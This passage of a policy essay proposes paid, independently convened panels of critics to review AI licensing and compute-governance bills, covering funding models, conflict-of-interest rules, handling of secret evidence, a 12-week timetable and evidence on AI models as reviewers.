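The new licences do not apply to buyers with headquarters in the United States. A careful reader would ask whether "headquarters" means the buyer's own offices or those of its owner. Nine days after the announcement, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported that some US-based companies with Chinese ownership had leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

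An essay could have identified the ambiguity from the announcement's text alone. Discovering that such buyers existed took reporting, and counting them would take customs and company records.

Court cases give critics other facts they lack. EconoTimes summarised five US prosecutions of 14 defendants accused of moving Nvidia equipment to China through seemingly legitimate companies and intermediate countries. In one case, prosecutors allege that the people involved deceived inspectors about equipment that had already left. Some defendants in the five cases have pleaded guilty, while others deny the charges or have yet to appear in court.

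Before any of this, a critic could have warned that an inspection is weak if the owner knows when it will happen and can prepare. The warning would have been correct but not very useful, because officials also needed to know how often owners cheat. They cannot learn this from prosecutions, since prosecutors bring the cases they can prove. A Taiwanese indictment alleges that 74 of 130 servers in one purchase reached China, but officials cannot infer from that purchase what share of all exports do.

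Random, unannounced inspections would give a better estimate. But if inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen sites and found nothing wrong, as many as 3 percent of all sites could still be diverting chips, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

A scholar invited to write a 20-page essay also cannot establish what Nvidia knew, because scholars, unlike prosecutors, cannot demand the company's emails. In October, US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reported that 15 national security and AI policy specialists sent the Justice Department a letter the following month, asking it to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of diversion. Nvidia's board announced its own committee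 the same day.

The table shows which questions about a compute rule a critic could answer by reading it, and which need other evidence.

| Question | What would answer it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a distilled model's total include the larger model's training? | Reading the definition | Not under the EU guidelines |
| Do extra duties apply to computing spent on answers? | Reading the law | Not in any regime that *Beyond Training* reviewed |
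| Does an exemption for US buyers cover foreign-owned ones? | Reading the rule, then ownership records | At least two Californian buyers had Chinese owners |
| How fast does the computing needed for an ability fall? | Repeated measurement | Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year |
| Can software recognise a training run from power and network use? | A trial against people trying to hide one | 95 percent accuracy when nobody was hiding anything |
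| Can a location check withstand a hostile owner? | A trial in which experts try to defeat it | A plausible design, not yet proven against attack at scale |
| What share of exported chips reaches forbidden buyers? | Random inspections | Individual prosecutions only |

Critics can still improve the tests. For the location check, an engineer might ask that the trial include chips in places with slow internet connections, where honest owners are most likely to fail. A privacy lawyer might ask what the operator records and how soon it deletes the data. The sponsors should also decide before the trial how many false alarms they would accept, because once they have paid for the equipment, they will be tempted to call any result a success.

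## Who would choose the critics, pay them and trust them?

An independent convenor should choose the critics, under published rules that reserve seats for people who dislike the proposal. A review with 16 critics would cost about $300,000, which is very little compared with spending on AI politics. But every likely funder has some stake in the result, so the rules on money and publication matter as much as the choice of critics.

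### Four ways to fill 16 seats

The quickest way to choose critics is to let the author do it. A bill's sponsors know the subject and will probably read essays by critics they chose. But authors tend to invite people whose work they respect, and they more easily respect work that shares their premises. Gastil and Wright had no votes to lose, yet all the respondents to their proposal on sortition saw some use for lotteries in politics. A senator's staff would have more reason to avoid hostile critics, because opponents could quote a harsh essay in debate.

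An independent convenor, such as a university centre or a retired judge, has no draft law to defend. The remaining bias is that convenors invite people they have met, often at conferences funded by somebody with an interest in AI. Still, one named person can give a reason for each invitation, and anyone who objects to the list knows whom to ask.

Opposing camps could instead nominate eight critics each. This guarantees real opposition, and a camp would find it awkward to dismiss a review by people it had picked. But somebody has to decide what the camps are. The obvious pair in 2026 would be the two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes one network, Leading the Future, as wanting light regulation and one national rulebook, with OpenAI's president among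 its biggest donors. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. If these two filled the panel, groups with AI industry funding would have chosen both halves, and civil-liberties lawyers and foreign governments might have no seat. Camps also tend to nominate loyal advocates. Each side could be allowed to strike out a few of the other's nominees, but it would probably strike out the most effective critics.

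If critics are drawn by lot from a pool of qualified people, nobody makes the final choice. Bias can still enter through the definition of "qualified". Requiring publications on AI, for example, would probably exclude people who have inspected nuclear power stations. A random draw can also miss a minority view. If a tenth of the pool opposes licensing outright, a draw of 16 has about a 19 percent chance (0.9<sup>16</sup>) of including none of those opponents.

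The methods work better together. The convenor could publish eight categories of critic and take comments on them before any names are known. Anyone, including the bill's sponsors and opponents, could then nominate critics. The convenor would remove unqualified nominees, giving written reasons, and draw two names by lot from each shortlist. Opponents' own organisations should instead fill the seats for outright opponents, because people who sincerely oppose the bill make better critics than people assigned to oppose it.

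### A roster for a licensing bill

The roster below has two seats in each category. The last column gives the part of the bill each pair would be best placed to examine.

| Category | First seat | Second seat | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | A company that trains frontier models | A smaller company close to the size threshold | What a review costs and how long it takes |
| Open-weight builders | A company that publishes its models' parameters | A university or volunteer project | Approval of models that nobody can recall |
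| Safety researchers | Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities | Someone who has published on how such tests fail | The evidence needed for approval |
| Civil-liberties lawyers | A specialist in free speech | A specialist in privacy and searches | Appeals, inspections and the power to refuse |
| Former regulators | Someone from drug regulation | Someone from nuclear or bank supervision | Staffing, deadlines and capture |
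| Economists | A specialist in competition | A specialist in the costs of regulation | Fees and the effect on new companies |
| Foreign officials | Someone from the European Union | Someone from a country that buys American AI | Overlapping rules and access to models |
| Outright opponents | Someone who wants no licences | Someone who wants a ban and thinks licences too weak | Whether the law should exist |

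Six of these people, the developers, open-weight builders and opponents, are included because they have an interest or a fixed position, so it would be silly to disqualify a developer for working at an AI company. The other ten should have no current financial interest in the outcome, and readers should be able to see who belongs to which group.

Serving foreign officials can rarely criticise another country's bill in public, so recently retired ones would be more useful. The roster also lacks a maintainer of widely used software, and the convenor should give one of the economists' seats to a maintainer when the bill is mainly about hacking. For a compute-governance bill, a chip engineer and a customs investigator would be more useful than two builders of open-weight models.

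### What would the review cost?

An illustrative budget of $300,000 would cover sixteen fees of $10,000 ($160,000), travel at $2,500 a person ($40,000) and a part-time convenor and editor (perhaps $100,000). Meeting by video would save most of the travel money. The budget excludes legal advice, the sponsors' staff time and a secure room for reading secret documents.

If a critic worked for 80 hours, as the median sceptic did in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, a $10,000 fee would be $125 an hour. This is reasonable pay for an academic but very low for a corporate lawyer. Paying nothing would save more than half the budget, but most critics would then come from employers that could afford to lend them, and few small organisations can.

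AI companies spend far more than this on politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That would have paid for one review every four days. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In one New York primary, the two super PAC networks spent $21.3 million, enough for 71 reviews, supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

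Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI. Reviewing all of them would cost about $30 million, less than the $37 million that the same three companies have spent on lobbying since the start of 2024. Many of the bills are too minor to be worth reviewing, and cost is not the main obstacle to reviewing the rest.

However, large spending does not guarantee influence. Stan reports that Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, while its rival spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest general-election races also lost. Lobbying also covers matters such as government contracts, which have little to do with safety law. A legislator might therefore take a cheap review seriously, particularly if the reviewers had no commercial interests at stake.

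### Does the payer change the conclusions?

The best measurements of how sponsorship relates to findings come from medicine. In a review published by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the second ratio, if 60 of every 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

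The usual checks on research quality did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies prefer to test products they expect to succeed. But they can also compare their product with a weak rival treatment, or leave disappointing results unpublished. A funder can therefore influence the evidence even when every published study is honest and competent.

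A critical essay leaves its writer more freedom than a drug trial does, so who pays may affect the conclusions more. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the rest, though both groups were interpreting much the same research. The tobacco industry is an extreme case, and it may have hired people who already agreed with it. But a company that paid for the review of an AI bill could also choose critics who shared its views.

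Studies of AI research have measured its corporate funding better than the effects of that funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) traced the funding of computer scientists at four leading universities and found that most of those with identifiable funding had taken some from large technology companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss and colleagues, 2025) compared safety research from five AI companies and six universities. It found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and that it paid less attention to harms in use, such as errors in medicine and finance. Neither study compared the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers on the same question, but the second suggests looking for bias in the topics that nobody raises.

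### Who could pay?

Government funding is arguably the most neutral between companies, but the government may also have written the proposal, and it can stop paying when it dislikes the critics' conclusions. The US Congress once had its own body for such work, the Office of Technology Assessment, whose board had equal numbers from each party. The office cost a little over $20 million a year, and Congress closed it in 1995 after some Republicans complained that it was slow, redundant or biased.

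**AI companies** have the most money and the most obvious interest in the outcome. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms, and objects that such sums drown out everyone else. Anthropic has funded a group that wants more regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for secure AI, went too far when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Sledge notes, however, that Anthropic barred the group it funded from spending its gifts on elections. Opponents of licensing would hardly trust a review that Anthropic paid for, and supporters would not trust one paid for by OpenAI's investors.

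A compulsory levy would be better than gifts because no company could withdraw its share after a bad review. A law would require every developer above a set compute threshold to pay into a common fund. Ten developers would owe $30,000 each for a review of this size. The levy could not fund any reviews until that law passed.

One possible funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It is among the largest funders of work on AI risk and could easily pay for a review. In February 2025 it announced about $40 million for technical safety research. But it has long treated AI catastrophe as a serious possibility, which is one of the points in dispute. Politico reported in 2023 that its money was supporting AI advisers in congressional offices, and that critics complained these advisers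 drew attention to distant dangers at the expense of present ones. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A foundation can influence a review without giving any instructions, because the people it already supports are the easiest to find. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited many of its participants who were concerned about AI risk through such contacts.

**Universities** can lend rooms, staff and a respectable name, and their professors can usually say what they like. Many also receive money from technology companies, as Abdalla and Abdalla found, and from federal agencies, so universities would be better as hosts than as the only funders.

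**Royalties** helped pay for Wright's later conferences and come with the fewest conditions, but they would not raise nearly enough. If a book of essays on a licensing bill earned $2 a copy, it would have to sell 150,000 copies to cover one review.

For a first trial, the most realistic arrangement is a joint grant from a foundation worried about AI catastrophe and one that thinks the worry is exaggerated. Each should pay half the total before the convenor invites anyone. If the trial worked, a levy could pay for later reviews.

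### Two opposed payers at the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has run on money from opposing sides since 1980. Its founders created it because government and industry each needed research on vehicle emissions that the other would believe, according to the Institute's *Strategic Research Plan* (2025). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates emissions, pays for part of the Institute's work, and the makers of cars, trucks and engines pay for another part. The EPA describes the Institute as an independent non-profit corporation with a charter to conduct and evaluate research.

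A committee of scientists, rather than either sponsor, chooses and oversees the studies. A second committee, which had no part in choosing them, examines the results and writes a commentary. The Institute publishes each study together with its commentary, even when the sponsors dislike the results. It takes no position on what the law should be.

The Health Effects Institute's most famous work was a review of other people's research. In the 1990s two large studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA used them in setting new limits in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress doubted the studies and wanted the underlying data, which included private medical information. The Institute recruited a new team, gave it access to the data and published the reanalysis in 2000. According to the Institute's *Annual Report 2025*, the reanalysis confirmed the original findings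 and protected the participants' privacy.

The review did not persuade everyone. Opponents of the limits kept complaining about "secret science", and a House committee subpoenaed the data in 2013. In January 2021 the EPA itself issued a rule giving less weight to studies whose data were not public, but a court threw the rule out within weeks. A fair review can settle a scientific doubt for most people without changing the minds of committed opponents.

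The Institute's reviewers also missed an error in a large study that the Institute had funded. In 2002, two years after the study was published, the Johns Hopkins University scientists who conducted it found that a default setting in their statistical software had inflated the results. Correcting the error lowered the estimated rise in daily deaths for a given increase in particles from 0.41 to 0.27 percent. The Institute published the corrected analyses, which still showed an effect.

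Funding from two opposed sponsors is less secure than it looks, because either can do great damage by leaving. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its funding from the EPA and vehicle makers as typically balanced. In the year to June 2025 the agency paid $7.4 million in total and industry $5.3 million. But the EPA's grants for the main air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while its contracts for energy research more than doubled. The Institute spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets were $5.9 million, down from $10.6 million two years earlier.

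The Health Effects Institute receives money from ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, and lists employees of both among the 2025 peer reviewers for its newer energy programme. These employees may know more about oil wells than any other reviewer on the list, and the Health Effects Institute at least publishes their names and employers.

A similar body for AI would need a government that wanted regulation and companies that wanted to limit it, each willing to pay for results it might dislike. Vehicle makers had a reason to agree, because the EPA was going to regulate emissions anyway and they preferred rules based on good evidence. AI companies have less reason to agree while they can still hope to avoid a licensing law.

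### California pays the utilities' opponents

California requires electricity, gas, water and telephone companies to pay for some of the people who argue against them. When a utility asks the state's Public Utilities Commission for higher rates, consumer and environmental groups can join the case as "intervenors". If they show financial hardship and make a "substantial contribution" to the decision, the commission orders the utility to pay their lawyers and experts. The utility recovers the money from its customers and has no control over who receives it.

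The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013) cites a case in which the commission credited one group with saving customers an estimated $354 million and awarded it $784,000. The commission made that estimate while justifying the award, so it may be too high, but even a tenth of the saving would be about 45 times the award.

The programme's legal aims, as Public.Law reproduces them, include effective participation by all groups with a stake in utility regulation. But the auditor found that ten groups received 84 percent of the $25.5 million the commission awarded for 337 claims between 2008 and 2012. The largest recipient is The Utility Reform Network, which was awarded $24.8 million of the $26.4 million it requested between 2020 and early 2024, according to a newspaper article on its website. Awards are even more concentrated in California's separate scheme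 for insurance cases, where one group, Consumer Watchdog, earned $1.4 million in 2025, nearly all the money awarded that year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). These groups may be the best at the work, but a panel of AI critics drawn from the same few organisations for every bill would soon become predictable.

Payment is also slow. State law gives the commission 75 days to decide a claim, but it met that deadline for only 6 percent of the claims in the audit. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists 137 claims, worth about $20.6 million in total, that were still awaiting payment on 24 August 2026. The oldest dated from January 2023, and about two-fifths of the money was for The Utility Reform Network.

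Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Participation*, interviewed people who depend on these payments. One frequent participant had calculated that payment came an average of 30 months after a case opened. Groups without savings borrow at 9 or 10 percent interest while they wait, so they can lose money even when the commission pays the whole claim. Westbrook and Ung-Kono work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which had about $525,000 in claims on the August list, but the auditor's figures support their complaint.

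The "substantial contribution" test would do the most harm in a review of legislation. In 2011 AT&T withdrew its plan to buy T-Mobile before the commission had decided on it. The commission paid the intervenors anyway, and AT&T sued. In 2016 and 2018, an appeal court held that the commission could pay only for arguments that had succeeded in an order or ruling. This rule protects customers from paying for useless work, but it also rewards critics for saying what the judge is likely to accept. Few sponsors will accept advice to drop their bill, so a critic who gave it would seldom be paid under such a test.

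Paying in advance removes these problems, though it may not bring in many new people. Maine used to pay at the end of a case, and nobody applied. It now offers money from the start, and so far only one group has taken it. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that newcomers also need help with the procedure. In a review of AI regulation, this help could be a few hours with a legislative lawyer for a critic from a small organisation.

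### Whom do the National Academies exclude?

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advise the government through committees of unpaid experts. A 1997 law requires them to announce the names of proposed members and let the public comment. They must also try to balance each committee's points of view and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. They may appoint someone with a conflict if they need that person's knowledge, but they must disclose the conflict.

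The Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a bias. A conflict is an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give somebody an unfair advantage. A bias is a strong opinion, which the Academies can accept if other members have different ones. The distinction is useful for AI, where nearly every expert has published an opinion, because it would let a convenor seat a fierce critic of licensing while refusing an economist who owns shares in an AI company.

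The rules have gaps, however. The policy that the Academies adopted in 2003 counted only current interests as conflicts, so it did not cover someone who had sold shares last month or hoped for a job next year. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab (2017) examined the committee behind a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops and found that 6 of its 20 members had financial conflicts, such as patents or research money from companies, that the report did not disclose. The Academies replied that they had followed their policy. That may be true, but a policy that allows such omissions is not very reassuring.

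Rules for members also don't cover gifts to the institution. In 2023 the New York Times reported that while the Academies were advising the government on pain and opioids, they had received about $19 million from members of the Sackler family, whose company made the opioid OxyContin. A convenor for AI bills should therefore disclose its donors in the same detail as it discloses the critics' income.

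For the ten independent seats, the rule should cover the past three years and any talks about future jobs. It also needs to cover shares, which are likely to be worth much more than any fee. The Campaign Legal Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. A former employee who owns one hundred-thousandth of such a company has shares worth about $10 million, which could influence them far more than a $10,000 fee.

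### Rules that the losing side could accept

Whatever a review concludes, some people will dislike it. A developer may object to a review that favours licensing, or a campaigner to one that advises dropping the bill. They are more likely to trust the review if the convenor fixed the rules before anyone knew which side those rules would help.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is necessary but less effective than most people assume. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with advice from someone who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they didn't, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate. A convenor should therefore remove the conflicts it can, then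 disclose the rest.

Critics' fees should be equal and public. The convenor could pay half when a critic signs and half when the essay arrives on time, whatever its conclusion. Critics could still write to please people in the hope of being invited again, so no one should serve on two reviews in a row.

Critics also need a contractual right to publish. In 1987 a drug company paid for a study at the University of California, San Francisco, that compared its thyroid medicine with cheaper versions. The contract forbade publication without the company's written consent. Betty Dong and her colleagues found that the products were equivalent, and the company blocked publication until 1997. The contract was worth about $250,000, slightly less than the review proposed here would cost. Under a better contract, the convenor would publish every essay on a set date and could edit only for length and legal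 risk. If the convenor missed the date, the critics could publish their essays themselves.

The sponsors should then answer each objection in writing. They could mark it as accepted, rejected or in need of more evidence, and give a reason and the clause number. To keep the work manageable, the editor would combine duplicate objections and check the wording with the critics. A one-sentence answer would have been enough for the FRONTIER Act's missing whistleblower section. Each critic should also be allowed a short final reply, because a sponsor can easily answer a weaker objection than the one the critic made.

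Such rules could also make a worthless review look respectable. In an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), people judged a decision fairer if they had been allowed to speak first, and somewhat fairer even if they spoke only after it was final. Sponsors could exploit this by holding a courteous review of a text they did not intend to change. The written answers give some protection, since anyone can count how many objections led to an amendment.

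### What can critics publish if the evidence is secret?

The evidence for an AI safety law may include a company's unpublished test results, details of its security, or intelligence about foreign programmes. Critics who cannot see this material may attack a clause that has a good reason behind it, but if they are given access, they may never be able to explain publicly why a clause is wrong.

Trade secrets are easier to handle than classified information. The owner of a trade secret can agree to release part of it, and American courts routinely let outside lawyers and experts read confidential business documents under an order not to disclose them. The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of private medical data worked similarly. A critic of a licensing bill could report how often a test had missed a dangerous ability without describing the ability.

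The government decides who may read classified material and what they may say afterwards. Background checks can take months, and some of the foreign critics on the roster would probably never pass them. Readers' obligations can last for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about Vietnam without submitting it for the review his contract required. In 1980 the US Supreme Court made him give up all his earnings from it, although the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

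American surveillance law offers a partial model. The court that approves secret surveillance used to hear only from the government. Since 2015 it has had a panel of at least five outside lawyers with security clearances, and it can ask them to argue the other side in important new cases. The government must consider publishing a version of each significant opinion with the secrets removed. The court can now hear from an informed opponent of the government, but the public still has to take much of the argument on trust.

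An AI review could require only a few critics to keep secrets. Perhaps four of the 16 would see confidential evidence, and the other 12 would remain free to argue from public information. Otherwise a company could silence its best-informed critics by sharing confidential information with them. The four should submit their public essays before they read any confidential evidence, so that anyone could see what they had worked out for themselves and no company could later claim that they had taken it from its files.

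After reading the evidence, each of the four could publish a short statement in a form agreed beforehand. Each would name the clauses that the evidence concerned, say whether it supported them, undermined them or made no difference, and list any request that the company or the government had refused. For example, a critic might write: "I read the test results offered in support of section 4. They do not justify a threshold this high, and the company refused to show me the failed tests." Readers could not check the critic's judgement of the results, but they would know to ask the company for the failed tests. A retired judge with a security clearance could settle disputes over wording within two weeks.

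## Can the review be done before the proposal is out of date?

A convenor could finish a useful review in 12 weeks by recruiting a pool of critics in advance. Some bills change faster than that, so the critics' first drafts would have to reach the sponsors about halfway through the review.

### The case against waiting

The Real Utopias volumes followed their conferences by about three years, and at that pace a review of AI regulation would be nearly worthless. Even at the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh of the computing power to reach the same ability after three years, so an essay on a compute threshold would discuss a number that no longer marked the same danger. A proposal can also change much sooner. In the seven weeks between the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors added an emergency power that no critic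 of the June draft could have examined.

Delay also favours anyone who wants no new rule, because the existing law stays in force while critics write. A company that dislikes a licensing bill can keep asking for more study until the Congress ends and the bill expires. Some of these requests will be sincere, and legislators cannot easily tell which.

This objection is decisive against a review that can hold up a bill for as long as anyone has questions. It is much weaker against a review that runs alongside committee work and ends on a fixed date, because opponents gain nothing by prolonging it.

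Even if a bill had to wait for the review, the delay might be worthwhile. Suppose that a law would halve a steady risk of disaster over the next five years. Waiting 12 weeks would lose almost 5 percent of that protection. The review would make up the loss if it improved the law enough to cut the risk by a little over 52 percent instead of 50. Missing the political opening would lose far more protection. Even if the review raised the cut to 60 percent, waiting would do more harm than good if it added more than about a 13 percent chance that the law never passed.

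### Does extra procedure slow rules down?

Many American legal scholars believe that procedure has "ossified" rulemaking. Pierce (2014), in a summary of *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, defines ossification as notice and comment taking a long time and using a lot of an agency's resources. On this view, courts, presidents and Congress have added so many demands since the mid-1970s that agencies issue needed rules late or not at all.

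In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee collected the rules that the US Interior Department proposed and issued through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years before 1976 with the supposedly ossified years afterwards. The department kept issuing many rules fairly quickly, and they called the evidence for serious ossification "mixed at best". Their survey of 1,460 leaders of state agencies, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), again concluded that fears of ossification may be exaggerated. In *Ossification's Demise?*, Johnson found that the Environmental Protection Agency generally finished its rules within 1.5 to 2 years, and took little longer under the strictest procedures.

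Pierce replied that nothing in the Interior Department study undermined the thesis. Counts of finished rules do miss any rule that an agency never proposed because it expected trouble, a possibility Johnson also raised about the environmental rules. It is also hard to show that procedure caused a particular delay. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) points out that a rule that spent years under White House review may have been waiting for officials to agree.

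Agencies also choose how fast to make rules. Rachel Augustine Potter's *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus and found evidence that agencies hurry when the politics favour them and otherwise wait for a better moment. An agency could therefore use an outside review as an excuse for a delay it already wanted.

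For a rule that takes 18 to 24 months, 12 more weeks would add 12 to 15 percent. This seems tolerable, but Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) warns that agencies already face many procedural requirements and that the public suffers when useful rules come late. A compulsory review would also give the losing side something new to sue over, so a voluntary review would be safer, at least at first. None of these studies covers legislatures, where a delay of a few weeks can matter more because the session ends on a fixed date.

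### A 12-week timetable

The timetable assumes the 16 critics and the convenor described earlier.

| Week | What happens | What suffers compared with Wright's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The convenor fixes the text, draws critics from an existing pool and checks their interests | The search for unusual experts |
| 3–6 | Each critic writes up to 3,000 words | Original research |
| 7 | Critics and sponsors read all the essays | Very little |
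| 8 | Everyone meets for two days | Time for each essay |
| 9 | Critics revise, and the editor combines duplicate objections | Second thoughts |
| 10–11 | The sponsors answer each objection | The depth of the answers |
| 12 | Critics add short final replies, and the convenor publishes everything | The finished book |

The reading week is realistic because each essay is limited to 3,000 words. The sixteen essays total at most 48,000 words, which takes less than four hours to read once. At the meeting, each of the eight pairs of critics could have an hour, with two hours left for the proposal as a whole.

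In a shorter review, critics can still take the most valuable steps, which are writing before they talk, reading one another's essays and receiving answers. Eight weeks were enough for the Forecasting Research Institute's participants to find out why they disagreed about AI risk.

The short schedule affects recruitment most. Eighty hours over four weeks is half a full-time job, and few people can clear that much time at two weeks' notice. Officials and company engineers may also need their employers' permission. The convenor should therefore take nominations and check qualifications once a year, before anyone knows which bill is coming.

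The timetable also leaves little time for research. The case studies for the 2000 conference on participatory government could not have been done in a month. A critic on this timetable can point out that nobody knows how many staff a licensing office needs, but will rarely have time to find out. One week of revision is enough to drop a mistaken objection, but not to rethink a position.

The Great American AI Act shows how the timetable would work when a bill's text changes. A review that began when the bill was released on 4 June would have produced its essays by 16 July, a week before the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. The full review would have appeared on 27 August, too late for that bill but 12 weeks before Trahan's November revision. Sponsors should therefore see the essays as soon as the critics submit them. The editor should also index objections by subject as well as clause,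 since most clause numbers became useless when the sponsors shortened the bill.

### Reviewing a design before anyone needs it

Critics could avoid the rush by reviewing a model licensing statute, a template for legislators to copy, before a political opening arrives. They could then spend a year on the review and do some of the missing research. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that governments decide when the regulatory cycle begins, so they can take their time drafting a text before releasing it.

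Drafters in a hurry copy existing texts, as federal drafters did with California's SB 53, so they would probably use a well-tested template after the next alarming incident. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts could also serve as templates once they expire in January 2027.

Some parts of a template would last longer than others. A rule that the regulator, not the developer, assigns the testers should still make sense in five years, but a compute threshold might be out of date in one. The drafters could put all such numbers in a separate schedule and ask a few critics to review it every six months.

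A template has no sponsor who needs votes, so nobody in office has to answer its critics. It also leaves out political bargains, such as the one that put preemption into the Great American AI Act. When a real bill appeared, critics would still need a few weeks to examine whatever its sponsors had changed from the template.

Publishing a proposal's faults can also help people exploit them. *Can we rely on law* warns that regulators draft in public while companies adjust their behaviour in private. The risk is smaller for a template because its drafters can fix loopholes before the text binds anyone.

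### AI models as extra critics

In July 2026 a writer spent about a week going through all 269 pages of the Great American AI Act, section by section, with Anthropic's Fable model. They found that the draft doubled the maximum fine for wire fraud to $2 million but set a maximum of $1 million for fraud committed with AI. Read literally, the draft would have halved the maximum fine for anyone who used AI. It also did not say what would happen if a court struck down only part of it, so the federal safety duties might be lost while the ban on state laws survived. Another gap would have let a company assess one version of a model and release a different one.

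These findings are useful and cover parts of the bill mostly ignored in the public argument over preemption. But the writer published them the week the FRONTIER Act appeared, too late to shape it. The writer also did not say which faults the model had found or how many of its suggestions were wrong.

#### What the trials on scientific papers found

Conferences on AI have measured this kind of help more carefully, though on research papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in which an AI system advised human reviewers. It pointed out vague, mistaken or rude comments in their reviews but did not suggest new criticisms. Of the reviewers who received advice, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group.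 Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, although the team had picked reviews whose writers took most of the advice. The system cost about 50 cents a review and had no significant effect on which papers the conference accepted.

A convenor could use such a system in week 6 to ask a critic which clause they object to and what wording would fix it. The results give little reason to expect clearer essays to change a legislature's decision.

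AI systems can also write the whole critique. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that another conference produced AI reviews of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors, but thought they gave too much weight to minor issues. About half of the reviewers and organisers who responded agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught.

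Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The scientists rated 60 percent of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent of those from each paper's best human reviewer. About 14 percent of the model's criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 8 percent of the human reviewer's. About a quarter of the criticisms from the three models tested matched nothing that the human reviewers had raised. Newer models may well do better, but a bill's faults, unlike a paper's, often depend on how courts and companies will behave.

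#### Critics who all ask the same model

In the same study, criticisms from two different AI models overlapped 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two humans. A panel of AI critics would therefore lose much of the variety that makes a large panel worthwhile.

Human panels may be losing variety too. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how much the problems raised by different reviewers of the same ICLR paper overlapped. The overlap rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027, and the average number of new problems added by a third review fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped more than other pairs. But overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, and Gusev does not claim to have shown that AI caused the change.

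Forbidding critics to use AI would probably not work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5 percent of surveyed reviewers under a complete ban at another 2026 conference admitted using it anyway. The convenor should ask critics to disclose how they used AI, and run several models on the bill separately. Critics should see the models' list of faults only after submitting their own essays, so that it adds to their ideas without replacing them.

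#### Searching for loopholes

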